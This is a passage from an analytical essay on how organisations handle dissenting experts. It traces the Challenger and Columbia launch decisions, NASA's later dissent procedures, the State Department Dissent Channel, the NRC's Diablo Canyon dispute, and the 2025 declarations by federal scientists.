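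Richard Cook, who worked on the shuttle's budget at NASA headquarters, also warned his superior in writing on 23 July 1985 that potential seal failure was compromising flight safety (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

The forecast for Challenger's launch on the morning of 28 January was about 26°F (−3°C), after an overnight low of 22°F. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs the previous day's events, largely from testimony. Thiokol's engineers in Utah met that afternoon and telephoned Allan McDonald, the company's senior booster representative in Florida. He asked for a teleconference with NASA and told his colleagues in Utah that engineers, not programme managers, should make the recommendation.

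A first call began at 5:45 p.m. Eastern time. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, understood that Thiokol wanted to delay the launch. He suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought the call had raised only questions that needed study, and decided not to tell Aldrich.

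The main call began at 8:45 p.m., after Thiokol had faxed its charts. Boisjoly explained that cold would harden the rings, so that sealing the joint would be like "trying to shove a brick into a crack versus a sponge". Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the flight at 53°F had left far more soot, and that it was blacker. When asked to quantify the danger, he said he could not, but that the cold was "away from goodness". Lund then presented Thiokol's recommendation not to launch with the rings below 53°F.

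Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, objected that Thiokol was creating a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that under such a rule the shuttle might not fly until April. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation. But he said he would not launch against the contractor's advice, so Thiokol could probably have stopped the launch by repeating its recommendation.

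Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's booster manager, asked for five minutes off the line, but the break lasted about thirty. Boisjoly argued against launching with photographs of the soot, and his colleague Arnold Thompson did so with a sketch of the joint. Each stopped when he felt that no one was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager then decided to recommend launching. They reasoned that rings had sealed in tests even with large pieces cut out of them, and that the second ring would hold if the first did not.

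Kilminster read out the new recommendation at about 11 p.m. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and no one spoke. Boisjoly later testified that managers had the right to decide once they had heard an engineer's view. In Florida, McDonald argued for a delay before and after the announcement. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, and Kilminster signed it.

Mulloy and Reinartz spoke to Aldrich around midnight about the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. At 5 a.m. they told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that Thiokol had raised a concern and that they had resolved it, and showed him Kilminster's signed fax. Lucas did not pass the concern on either, because he was not in the reporting chain for the launch. The fax approving the launch therefore went further up the organisation than the charts that contradicted it. Aldrich and three other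 senior officials, including the launch director, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, when gas leaked through a joint in the right-hand booster.

Before earlier flights, Thiokol had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready. The night before Challenger's launch, it had to do the opposite. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," Lund testified, adding that he noticed the change only days later. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that the engineers could not have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of them held even on Challenger's last flight. There was no flight data below 53°F, so whichever side had to provide proof would lose the argument.

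### What happened to Boisjoly and McDonald

McDonald told the commission about the teleconference, according to the Online Ethics Center, and Boisjoly read the commissioners his memorandum. Thiokol then reassigned both men. William Rogers, who chaired the commission, objected publicly, and members of Congress pressured the company. Thiokol reversed McDonald's reassignment and put him in charge of redesigning the joint. He stayed with the company until he retired in 2001.

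Boisjoly fared worse, as colleagues shunned him and he left the company. Letters of Note, a collection of historical correspondence, describes him as forced out. He sued Thiokol unsuccessfully. In 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its award for scientific freedom and responsibility, and he spent much of his later life lecturing on engineering ethics.

### Flawed decision or normal practice?

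The Rogers Commission blamed a flawed decision process. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging to accommodate a major customer, and that Marshall tended to keep serious problems to itself. The commission thought the people who approved the launch would probably have postponed it if they had known all the facts. The House Committee on Science and Technology, which reviewed the commission's work, blamed years of poor technical decisions more than poor communication.

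In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that engineers and managers had gradually come to accept damage that the original design did not allow. Each time a flight survived O-ring damage, they analysed the damage, found a reason to consider it tolerable and widened the range they would accept. She called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, people at NASA and Thiokol mostly followed the rules. Those rules required numbers on the night of the teleconference, and Boisjoly had only a physical argument and photographs.

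Much of the testimony supports her. Mulloy had waived a formal launch constraint on the seals for six flights in a row. Marshall did not classify ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the system that would have brought it to Aldrich's attention. Boisjoly himself presented a chart that night with the rationale for continuing to fly in normal conditions.

Normalisation is less able to explain why reports kept omitting the most alarming material. Thiokol held back its test results for about four months, and Boisjoly says NASA managers made him tone down his view that cold was to blame. Vaughan's account can explain some of this, since Mulloy sincerely thought that the matter should be handled at his level and that he had resolved it. But Lovingood, working under the same rules, thought that Aldrich should be told.

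If the trouble was communication, NASA needed to make sure that objections reached senior officials. That might not have been enough if the trouble was what people had learned to accept, because a senior official who received Boisjoly's charts might have found them as weak as Mulloy did.

### Did the engineers present their data badly?

Edward Tufte, a statistician and graphic design specialist, partly blamed the charts that engineers used to argue against launching Challenger. In *Visual Explanations* (1997), he pointed out that none of them plotted seal damage against temperature for every flight. The engineers and managers argued mainly about two damaged flights, one cold and one warm, which made temperature look irrelevant. But all four flights with O-rings at 63°F or below had seal damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

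Boisjoly and three colleagues, including Wade Robison, replied to Tufte in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002). They objected that he had plotted the wrong kind of damage, mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures, and used temperatures the engineers did not have that evening. They also thought he had misunderstood the engineers' argument, which was about how slowly a cold O-ring would respond.

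NASA officials told the commission that the engineers' data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. A plot that included the undamaged flights would have been a good reply to the point about the 75°F launch. But the engineers had only a few hours to prepare, and Boisjoly had been trying since October to get more test data on cold rings. The gaps in their case resulted partly from the neglect he had complained about in his October report.

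### Columbia and the unsent email

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to regard these strikes mainly as damage to repair between missions. Engineers who studied the launch film the next day could not see whether the wing had a hole, so they wanted the military to photograph the shuttle in orbit.

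Engineers made three separate requests for pictures of Columbia, and none succeeded. Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, had begun asking the Defense Department for help. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked who required the pictures. She found no one with a formal requirement, and NASA withdrew the request on 22 January. No one had directly asked the engineers assessing the damage.

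Rodney Rocha, a NASA structural engineer who helped to lead that assessment, had already asked by email whether NASA could "petition (beg)" for outside help. When he learned of the refusal, he drafted a stronger message that called the decision "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)", warned of possibly grave hazards, and reminded readers of the NASA safety posters that told staff to speak up. He printed the draft and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it. He later said he had felt too low in the organisation to challenge Ham. On 24 January a manager told Ham's team that the foam posed no threat to the flight, and the engineers' uncertainty received little attention. Columbia broke apart during its return on 1 February.

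The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, gave NASA's organisation and the foam equal weight as causes of the accident. It found that engineers had again been required to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. They needed pictures to show damage, but their managers wanted evidence of damage before requesting any. The board also criticised leaders' failure to seek out dissenting views, the safety staff's dependence on the shuttle programme for funding, and the pressure to keep the space station on schedule. Vaughan advised the board, and its report compares the two accidents at length.

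Roberto (2026) recalls in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* that a study he wrote with two colleagues concluded that organisations tend to play down threats when the evidence is ambiguous. An earlier warning might have mattered for Columbia, because the investigation found that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but possibly feasible.

Rocha himself decided not to send his email because he thought it was out of place to write to people so far above him. A rule against retaliation would not have removed that worry, and there is no good evidence that he had seen others punished for speaking up.

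### What NASA changed

The investigation board recommended an independent technical authority, and NASA adopted a version of it. Senior engineering, safety and medical officials now report to the top of the agency without going through the managers responsible for cost and schedule. These officials must approve waivers of technical requirements, so a manager in Mulloy's position could no longer waive a safety requirement alone. NASA staff defended this independence in a public declaration in 2025.

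In 2007 NASA also added a procedure for dissenting opinions to its management rules. Staff who disagree with a decision may support it anyway or ask for a formal review. For a review, the dissenter and the decision-maker jointly write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons. They then take the document to the next level of management, and the dissenter can appeal as far as the Administrator, the agency's head. Like channels at some other American agencies, the procedure entitles dissenters to a hearing and a decision, but the decision may still go against them.

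Two senior NASA officials had openly opposed a launch a year before the agency issued these rules. In June 2006 managers met to decide whether the shuttle Discovery should fly in July. Foam had come off the tank again on the previous year's flight, and NASA had still not redesigned one set of foam ramps. Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, and Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, both recorded "no go" on the readiness certificate. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that foam threatened the vehicle more than the crew, who could shelter in the space station until another shuttle fetched them. He also wanted to avoid a rush of flights before the shuttle's retirement. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, because they agreed that the crew could shelter in the station.

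Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely. In the terms used here, NASA tolerated the dissent, in that the decision stood but everyone involved knew who disagreed and why. It is less certain whether the flight vindicated Griffin. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who had flown on the previous mission, claims that foam from the disputed ramps came off and narrowly missed the left wing. NASA judged that the tank had performed well.

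### Starliner

Starliner is a capsule Boeing built to carry astronauts to the space station. On its first crewed flight, in June 2024, several thrusters failed as it approached the station, and the two astronauts briefly lost full control. NASA and Boeing then argued for weeks about whether the pair should return in it. NASA brought the capsule back empty in September, and the astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

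In February 2026 NASA published a 311-page investigation. In passages that Roberto quotes, leaders of NASA's Commercial Crew Program and Boeing seemed ready to bring the crew home in Starliner before engineers had resolved the thruster problem. The technical authorities felt that these leaders undervalued or ignored their advice. The investigators found "organizational silence", and one witness compared opposing the leadership to "pushing a rock uphill". NASA had had a written procedure for 17 years, but another official complained that there was no "clear path for conflict resolution", according to a news report by Joey Roulette.

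The independent authorities still made a difference. The investigators found that officials above the programme had to step in to ensure that engineers analysed more data before the final decision. That decision was cautious and adopted the substance of the objections, which was easier because a second spacecraft could bring the crew home. Starliner's safe landing does not show that the objectors were wrong, because a capsule with a serious chance of failure will often land safely.

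Jared Isaacman, who became NASA Administrator in December 2025, classified the Starliner crew flight test as a Type A mishap, the agency's most serious category. According to NASA, he acknowledged that wanting two companies able to carry crews had influenced engineering decisions. He promised "leadership accountability" for what he called a "culture of mistrust", according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). Boeing replied that it had already made significant cultural changes.

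### The Artemis II heat shield

NASA's Orion capsule, built to take astronauts around the Moon, flew without a crew on the Artemis I test flight in 2022. Chunks of charred material broke away from its heat shield during the return. While engineers looked for the cause, they also studied whether to change the shield or the re-entry path, according to the NASA inspector general's report *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024). NASA concluded that gas had built up inside the material and cracked it. For the crewed Artemis II flight, NASA kept the shield already fitted and changed the re-entry path so that the shield would spend less time at the temperatures that caused the damage.

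Camarda, a heat-shield specialist who had left NASA, objected in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (2026). He argued that NASA's model was based on small flat samples and could not predict when large pieces would break off a curved shield five metres wide. He expected a new flight path to do little good because, he said, NASA's own data showed that 40 to 45 percent of the medium and large chunks had come off during the first burst of heating, before the phase NASA blamed. The Artemis II shield was also less permeable to gas than the first one, which he thought made it more likely to break up.

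Isaacman invited Camarda to a meeting with NASA's experts on 8 January 2026, with two reporters present. Camarda says that he had one day to read the technical documents, that he could not present his case, and that Isaacman opened by calling the decision final. A gentler press account, quoted in Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions*, describes Isaacman as accepting the decision after reviewing the data and hoping that access to the experts would ease his guests' concerns. In both accounts, the meeting was a chance to explain the decision rather than reopen it.

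Camarda no longer worked for NASA, so his case is a limited test of its internal procedure. But he reports that engineers filed a formal dissenting opinion years earlier, when the Orion programme replaced the original honeycomb heat shield with solid blocks, and that the programme's leaders dismissed it. He also says that the head of the independent review of the Artemis I damage told members early on that their report would contain no dissenting opinions.

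Artemis II flew in April 2026, and its crew returned safely. *Artemis II's last test*, in National Geographic, reported that Orion's manager, Howard Hu, had predicted before the flight that Orion would lose some charred material, but much less than on Artemis I. Engineers later found nine damaged spots, compared with 103 on Artemis I, according to an analysis that NASA published in October.

That is strong evidence against Camarda's claim that changing the path would do little. It is also better evidence than the safe flights that reassured managers before Challenger, because NASA had identified the cause, changed it and predicted the improvement. His criticism of the model is harder to settle with one flight, because engineers can correctly predict whether a change will increase or reduce damage without being able to calculate how much damage a different shield, or a different return, would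 suffer.

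## Do official dissent channels work?

NASA wrote its procedure for dissenting opinions in 2007, more than three decades after the State Department set up its Dissent Channel. Most users of the Dissent Channel are diplomats rather than scientists, but it is the oldest and best documented procedure of its kind. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, can file a non-concurrence against a draft awaiting approval, or a differing professional opinion against a position the agency has already adopted.

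The State Department rules below come from *Dissent Channel* (1998), a chapter of the department's staff manual. The Congressional Research Service (2017) described the channel in much the same terms. The NRC (2023) set out its procedure for differing professional opinions in a management directive, and shortened the procedure's deadlines in March 2026.

| | State Department Dissent Channel | NRC non-concurrence | NRC differing professional opinion |
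|---|---|---|---|
| What staff can dispute | Foreign policy, once ordinary channels have failed | A draft under review | An established technical, legal or policy position |
| Who may file | Employees who are US citizens, but not contractors or retirees | Employees | Employees and contractors, though only employees can appeal |
| Who answers | The Policy Planning Staff | The managers responsible for the document | A senior manager, after a panel reports; on appeal, usually the agency's top career official |
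| Deadline | Acknowledgement in 2 working days, reply normally in 30 to 60 | Formerly about 59 business days, now 11 to 15 | Formerly 135 business days, now 11 to 21 |
| Protection | Ban on reprisal; confidential handling | Ban on reprisal; no practical way to stay confidential | Ban on reprisal; a manager can file for an author who wants confidentiality |
| Publication | None, until declassification decades later | Possible if the author asks | Possible after the case closes, if the author asks |

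NRC staff whose objection fails must still carry out the decision.

### How the State Department's channel began

The State Department's Dissent Channel grew out of the Vietnam War. In 1970 more than 50 Foreign Service officers signed a letter opposing the invasion of Cambodia, and someone leaked it. According to Berndt and Holzer's *The State Department Dissent Channel*, President Nixon telephoned a senior official in the middle of the night to demand that the department fire the signers. They kept their jobs. In February 1971 the department told its staff that they could submit dissenting statements "without fear of pressure or penalty".

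Instructions issued that November stressed that dissent should stay inside the department, at least at first. The chair of the Open Forum, an association of younger officers, objected that nothing required the department to act on a dissent, and the forum asked for an office that would have to respond. In April 1972 the department gave that job to the Policy Planning Staff, which advises the Secretary of State. Younger officers were now owed a reply, and their superiors had a procedure that kept disagreement out of the newspapers.

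Supervisors cannot block a message sent through the State Department's Dissent Channel. An ambassador must transmit it promptly, and the Policy Planning Staff must send copies to the Secretary and several other senior officials. Managers may not mention it unfavourably in the author's performance evaluation. The department can dismiss anyone who retaliates, or who reveals a message or its author without permission. This confidentiality protects authors, but it also keeps Congress and the public from learning what the department's experts think.

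Staff have used the channel sparingly. Berndt and Holzer report five messages in 1971 and 1972, a record 33 in 1977, and an average of almost nine a year between 1972 and 2017. The department's retired files hold 404 messages. Staff may file so few because they settle most disagreements in meetings and ordinary memoranda, or because they are afraid to file.

There is some evidence that officers fear dissent could damage their careers. In the Foreign Service Journal (2015), an officer described asking past winners of a dissent award how to write a dissent message. One recalled spending many nights at his computer, imagining the ways it could ruin his career, before he pressed send. He advised that he "probably wouldn't do it".

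### Four State Department messages

In late March 1971 Pakistan's army began a campaign of killing in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. On 6 April American officials in Dhaka sent a telegram accusing their government of failing to denounce the atrocities, which they called "genocide". Berndt and Holzer refer to seven consulate staff, but the published text carries 20 names, including those of aid and information officials. Archer Blood, the consul general, authorised the telegram and added that he shared its views.

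Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger did not change course, because they needed Pakistan's president, who was carrying their secret messages to China. They had Blood removed from Dhaka, and he went to a personnel job in Washington. The State Department had promised only weeks before Blood's telegram that dissenters would face no penalty, though it had not yet created the formal dissent channel.

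In June 2016, 51 State Department officials used the department's Dissent Channel to urge limited air strikes on the Syrian government, which they hoped would force President Bashar al-Assad to negotiate. The message leaked within days. John Kerry, then Secretary of State, called it an important statement and met some of the signatories, but President Obama did not order the strikes. President Trump struck a Syrian air base the following April in response to a chemical attack, but there is no good evidence that the message influenced him.

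About 1,000 officials signed a message in early 2017 against Trump's order suspending entry to the United States from seven mainly Muslim countries. Reporters obtained a draft before it was filed. Sean Spicer, the White House press secretary, said the signatories should "either get with the program or they can go". The State Department's rules forbid discouraging people from using the channel, but they did not bind the White House. The administration rewrote the order after courts blocked it, so the dissent need not have played any part in the changes. The Supreme Court upheld the third version in 2018.

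The July 2021 cable from Kabul came closest to succeeding. On 13 July, 23 embassy staff warned that the Taliban were advancing fast and that the Afghan government might collapse soon after American troops left at the end of August. They asked the State Department to begin evacuation flights by 1 August and to register Afghans who had worked for the United States. Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, said he had read the cable and responded to it. The first evacuation flight for Afghan visa applicants reached the United States on 30 July. But the White House had announced those flights on 14 July, a day after the cable, so planning must have begun before the cable was sent. Kabul fell on 15 August, sooner than the staff had feared.

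A House committee subpoenaed the Kabul cable in 2023. The department resisted, arguing that disclosure would deter future dissenters, and eventually let committee members read a version without the names. The dispute shows that keeping dissent confidential to protect its authors can also spare a Secretary awkward questions about what he knew.

Famous messages are a poor sample of what the State Department's Dissent Channel does. The messages on Syria, the travel ban and Kabul all leaked, and they concerned presidential decisions, which a department can do little to reverse. Berndt and Holzer argue that other messages have prompted reviews, adjusted policies or changed their timing. Berndt is a department historian and Holzer used to oversee the channel, so they know the files well but also have reason to view the channel favorably. Outsiders cannot test their claim because recent messages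 are still classified.

### Michael Peck and the faults at Diablo Canyon

The NRC publishes some of its dissent cases, which makes it easier to follow one from filing to appeal. Michael Peck was the agency's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the California coast owned by Pacific Gas and Electric. In 2008 scientists identified the Shoreline fault, which runs less than a kilometre from the reactors. The company reported in 2011 that this fault and two others nearby could shake the plant harder than one of the earthquakes the plant's licence required it to withstand.

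The company and the NRC did not think this made the plant unsafe, because engineers had also evaluated it for a larger earthquake on the Hosgri fault, further offshore, and the new estimates fell within that limit. Much of the dispute was about what the licence required rather than how hard the ground might shake. Peck objected that the Hosgri evaluation used less conservative assumptions about how the plant's equipment would respond. Passing it therefore did not show that the equipment met the stricter requirement in the licence. He wanted the reactors shut down until the company proved that the equipment met that requirement or the NRC amended the licence.

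Peck first filed a non-concurrence in January 2012, while the NRC was preparing an inspection report on the plant. The non-concurrence did not change the agency's position, and that October the NRC told the company to treat the Shoreline fault as a lesser case covered by the Hosgri evaluation. In July 2013 Peck, who by then worked at the agency's training centre in Tennessee, filed a differing professional opinion.

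The current directive follows the same basic sequence. An author must identify the official position, explain the disagreement, say what could happen if the agency does nothing, and propose alternatives. An official screens the filing and may first try to settle the disagreement informally. A panel of NRC experts with no stake in the issue then reviews the filing, and the author can suggest panel members.

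The panel in Peck's case found no significant safety problem. Eric Leeds, who headed the office that regulates reactors, rejected the filing in May 2014, and Peck appealed. The Associated Press reported on his confidential filing in August, while the appeal was pending. In September Mark Satorius, the NRC's executive director for operations, rejected the appeal, and the agency released the case file.

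The procedure took about 14 months, and the reactors ran throughout. Still, senior officials had to answer Peck's argument in writing, which did not happen for Szilard or the Challenger engineers. Anyone can now compare the argument with the reply. The NRC later reviewed Diablo Canyon's earthquake risk again, as it did at other plants after the Fukushima disaster, and let it keep running. That supports the agency on safety but does not settle Peck's argument about the licence.

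An objection can also enter the record without a formal appeal. When NRC staff proposed changes to the reactor inspection programme, they told the commissioners in their paper that a colleague had filed a non-concurrence on one part of it. The commissioners thus knew before they voted that the staff were not unanimous.

### What the NRC's own reviews found

The NRC has repeatedly surveyed its staff about these procedures, and the results are worrying. *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (Government Executive, 2014) reports that, of those who answered a 2013 survey about filing non-concurrences, 75 percent reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63 percent felt excluded from work activities, and 25 percent thought they had missed promotions. A quarter reported verbal abuse from supervisors or colleagues. Only 32 percent said managers had fully considered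 their views before deciding.

These perceptions come from a small group. The NRC recorded no more than about 25 non-concurrences in any year from 2007 to 2019, and dissatisfied authors may have been more likely to answer. But the agency's inspector general substantiated several of the complaints about performance reviews. An NRC spokesman noted that the head of the risk analysis division had filed an objection that January and kept his post. His case offers limited reassurance because a division head has more protection than a junior inspector.

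Surveys of the whole workforce give less extreme results. In 2015, 68 percent of NRC employees said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and 77 percent thought it was safe to speak up. One in five had heard of someone who suffered a negative reaction in the past year after raising a differing view. Lochbaum (2018) reports these figures in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, written when he worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the agency.

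The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* reports that only 15 percent of staff would be willing to raise a safety concern through a differing professional opinion, and that 53 percent said their colleagues would not use a non-concurrence. Some of that reluctance may be harmless, since the NRC tells staff to try informal discussion first. Fear more likely explains the responses of the 13 percent who said in 2015 that they could not report a suspected violation of law without reprisal.

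Lochbaum took his figures from an internal NRC study of reprisal, which the agency released with some redactions in *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). According to the study, the data did not conclusively show that reprisal was pervasive or that the agency had a "chilled work environment", but perceptions of reprisal might be keeping staff from raising concerns.

Lochbaum replied that the NRC met its own definition of a chilled workplace, which is one where more than an isolated employee believes that dissent will be suppressed or punished. He is right about the wording, but some employees in any large organisation will believe this, so the definition cannot distinguish mild anxiety among staff from serious fear. His strongest-looking figure is that all the respondents to a 2016 survey of people who had filed differing professional opinions reported negative consequences,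 but by his own account there may have been only one respondent. His comparison with industry is more convincing, since the NRC has intervened at nuclear plants where smaller groups of workers were afraid to speak. Congress later required the NRC to report on how it was following up the study.

For another internal review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, Harrison (2018) collected more than 400 concerns about the procedures from staff, managers and outsiders. People who had filed objections mostly doubted that a sound objection would lead to the right decision. The managers who decided the cases mostly complained about how much time the cases took. Harrison called reconciling these complaints the biggest challenge of the project.

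He found that the NRC's tracking systems confirmed the complaints about delay but had no data to test the others. He also reported that people inside the agency widely agreed it would keep both procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal hearing. This is a reasonable argument for tolerating dissent, but a hearing alone will not satisfy an engineer who thinks a reactor is unsafe.

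### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Congress addressed the delays in the 2024 ADVANCE Act, which directed the NRC to ensure that a dissent's effect on decisions and schedules matched its importance to safety. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a wider reform of the agency to speed up licensing. The following month, former commissioners, managers and staff discussed the two dissent procedures at a workshop described in the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025).

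The NRC announced changes to its Differing Views Program on 6 March 2026. Staff now rank each filing by its importance to safety, check whether the agency has already dealt with the issue, and free reviewers from other work until they finish. Mike King, the executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that staff used the program's two procedures about ten times a year or fewer and that many of the issues were "not all that safety significant". According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), the agency tried the new approach on two non-concurrences and completed them in an average of 7.5 business days.

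A quick answer can help a dissenter, because one that arrives after the plant has restarted or the licence has been issued is of little use. Reviewers who have no other duties may also do better work. But the trial covered only two cases, and King's assurance that reviews will remain thorough has yet to be proven. The reform mainly addresses the managers' complaint in Harrison's review. Under the new target, a filing like Peck's would get about four weeks at most, whereas the original panel and decision took ten months. It would also be hard to rank at the outset, because Peck and his managers disagreed about how much the problem mattered.

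According to press reports, several hundred diplomats and aid officials signed a State Department dissent message in early 2025 protesting against the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development, but the dismantling went ahead. Jeremy Lewin, who helped carry it out, later became the department's director of policy planning, the official responsible for answering dissent messages. He left in late October 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump's State Department Hit by Exodus of Six Senior Officials Since October* (2026). While he held the post, anyone who objected to the dismantling through the channel would have received a reply from his office. The channel's written rules contain no safeguard against this conflict of interest. The NRC's panels are meant to be independent of the issue, although the manager who makes the final decision may not be.

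### The Food and Drug Administration

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for scientific disputes that arise when it reviews medicines and other products. Staff first appeal within their own part of the agency. They can then go to a board chaired by the chief scientist, which advises the commissioner. In a review that drew on a 2013 consultants' report, Harrison noted that the FDA's drug centre had an ombudsman to handle differing opinions, and that managers who rejected a recommendation had to explain why in writing. Harrison also attributed the centre's improved survey results to making differing opinions much more visible.

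The best-known case concerned eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. In 2016 Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, decided to approve it although her reviewers thought the evidence was too weak. Ellis Unger, a senior official under her, appealed. Robert Califf, the FDA commissioner, deferred to Woodcock. The agency approved the drug and published the record of the dispute, so doctors and insurers could consider Unger's reasons for thinking the drug unproven when deciding whether to prescribe or pay for it.

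### Containment or correction?

Critics see these channels as a way to manage dissenters. A 2011 article in the Foreign Service Journal argued that the Nixon administration had misrepresented the Dissent Channel to the public as a way to give ordinary diplomats more influence over policy. An unhappy official who files a message has less reason to go to a newspaper, and the department can say that it has listened. Senior officials also learn from the message who disagrees with them. State Department authors give their names, and the NRC does not accept an anonymous filing as a differing professional opinion. An author who asks a manager to file for her may still be easy to identify if few people know the subject.

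In The Foreign Service Journal (2011), defenders replied that no supervisor could stop or alter a message, and that some of the hundreds sent had led to policy changes, immediately or eventually. A written reply also commits officials to reasons that others can check later. The Peck and eteplirsen files support this argument, although neither dissenter won. So does the Kabul cable, which let investigators establish what the department had known in July and what it had done about it.

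There is good evidence that official dissent channels produce a record and a reply, at least where the agency publishes its cases. The evidence that they correct errors is much weaker. Crediting a channel whenever the policy eventually changes is generous, because policies change for many reasons and a message sent years earlier may have had nothing to do with it. The critics' case is also incomplete, because surveys show that many dissenters feel punished but don't establish whether their careers suffered more than those of colleagues who kept quiet, or whether they would have fared better by objecting outside the channel.

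Better outcome data would help decide between the two sides. For each filing, an agency could record what the author asked for, whether the decision changed, and whether managers attributed the change to the filing. It could then compare these results with similar decisions that nobody had formally challenged. Some years later, outside experts could judge who had been right in each dispute. If well-founded objections rarely changed anything, the critics would have the better case, even if every author had received a courteous reply on time. Agencies should also track authors' performance ratings, promotions and departures for several years and compare them with those of colleagues who had similar records before the filing. Because people who stay silent file nothing, agencies would also need regular anonymous surveys asking whether staff had held back a serious objection, and why.

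In 2018 the State Department declassified many dissent messages and replies that were at least 35 years old, so historians could now compare what the dissenters recommended with what the government did. The NRC's public case files would allow a similar study of technical disputes. But the NRC receives only about ten filings a year, so it would probably need a decade or more of cases to distinguish a real career penalty from chance.

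## What happened to the US government scientists who signed public declarations in 2025?

Between June and August 2025, scientists and other staff at five American agencies published letters of dissent instead of sending them through official channels. President Trump's administration had cancelled research grants, dismissed thousands of federal employees and proposed deep cuts to science budgets. The signers described the damage they thought this was doing to their agencies' work. Some received a polite reply, and others lost their jobs.

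The first letter came from staff of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most publicly supported medical research in the United States. Employees of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) followed three weeks later, and then staff at NASA, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which handles disaster relief. *EPA Alone Pursues Discipline Against Federal Workers Who Signed Dissent Letter* (2026), from Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), compared how the five agencies had treated the signers by May 2026. PEER is helping to represent six of the dismissed EPA employees, so it has reason to present the EPA as the exception.

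| Agency and letter | Date in 2025 | Signers at release | First response | Discipline | Policy result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, Bethesda Declaration | 9 June | 92 named, about 250 anonymous | A courteous reply, then a meeting | One organiser on paid leave for about six months, then reinstated | The director did not reverse the disputed policies |
| EPA, Declaration of Dissent | 30 June | About 160 current staff named, plus former and anonymous staff | About 145 people on leave within three days | About 15 dismissed, at least 50 suspended without pay | None; the agency announced the closure of its research office on 18 July |
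| NASA, Voyager Declaration | 21 July | About 290, many anonymous | No action against signers | None | Congress later rejected most of the proposed science cuts |
| NSF, Alexandria Declaration | Late July | 149, all but one anonymous | No action against signers | None | Congress later rejected most of the proposed cuts |
| FEMA, Katrina Declaration | 25 August | More than 180, about 35 named | More than a dozen people on paid leave | Leave lasted about eight months, then reinstatement | None known |

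The votes in Congress are weak evidence that the letters worked, because universities, companies and scientific societies had opposed the same cuts. PEER's heading for the other four agencies describes them a little too favorably. Common Dreams reported that FEMA briefly reinstated 14 signers, then put them back on leave in December. Eight months without access to one's work is a penalty, even though paid leave may not count as formal discipline.

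### The Bethesda Declaration

The NIH signers addressed their letter to the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, and had some reason to expect sympathy. At his confirmation hearing in March 2025, he had called dissent the very essence of science. The signers modelled their letter on a declaration against official policy that he had helped write in 2020. They objected that the administration was ending grants for political reasons, obstructing work with foreign scientists and dismissing essential staff, and they asked him to reverse these policies.

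Bhattacharya replied that the signers had fundamental misconceptions about NIH policy, including its support for international collaboration, but that respectful dissent in science was productive. In July he held a roundtable with signers. Neither gave them the reversals they wanted, but for several months the NIH fairly clearly tolerated their dissent.

In November the NIH put Jenna Norton, one of the declaration's leaders, on administrative leave. Her notice stated that the leave was "not being done for any disciplinary purpose". But *The Trump Administration is Violating the Whistleblower Protection Act and First Amendment* (2025), by Democrats on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, reports that an anonymous official at the agency's parent department told *The New York Times* that Norton was "a radical leftist" who had been put on leave for criticising the administration. If the official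 was right, the leave was retaliation and the notice concealed the reason. One unnamed person's remark does not prove this, although the NIH did single out an organiser while most other signers kept working. By May 2026 the agency had reinstated Norton, the only signer it had put on leave.

### The Great Barrington Declaration

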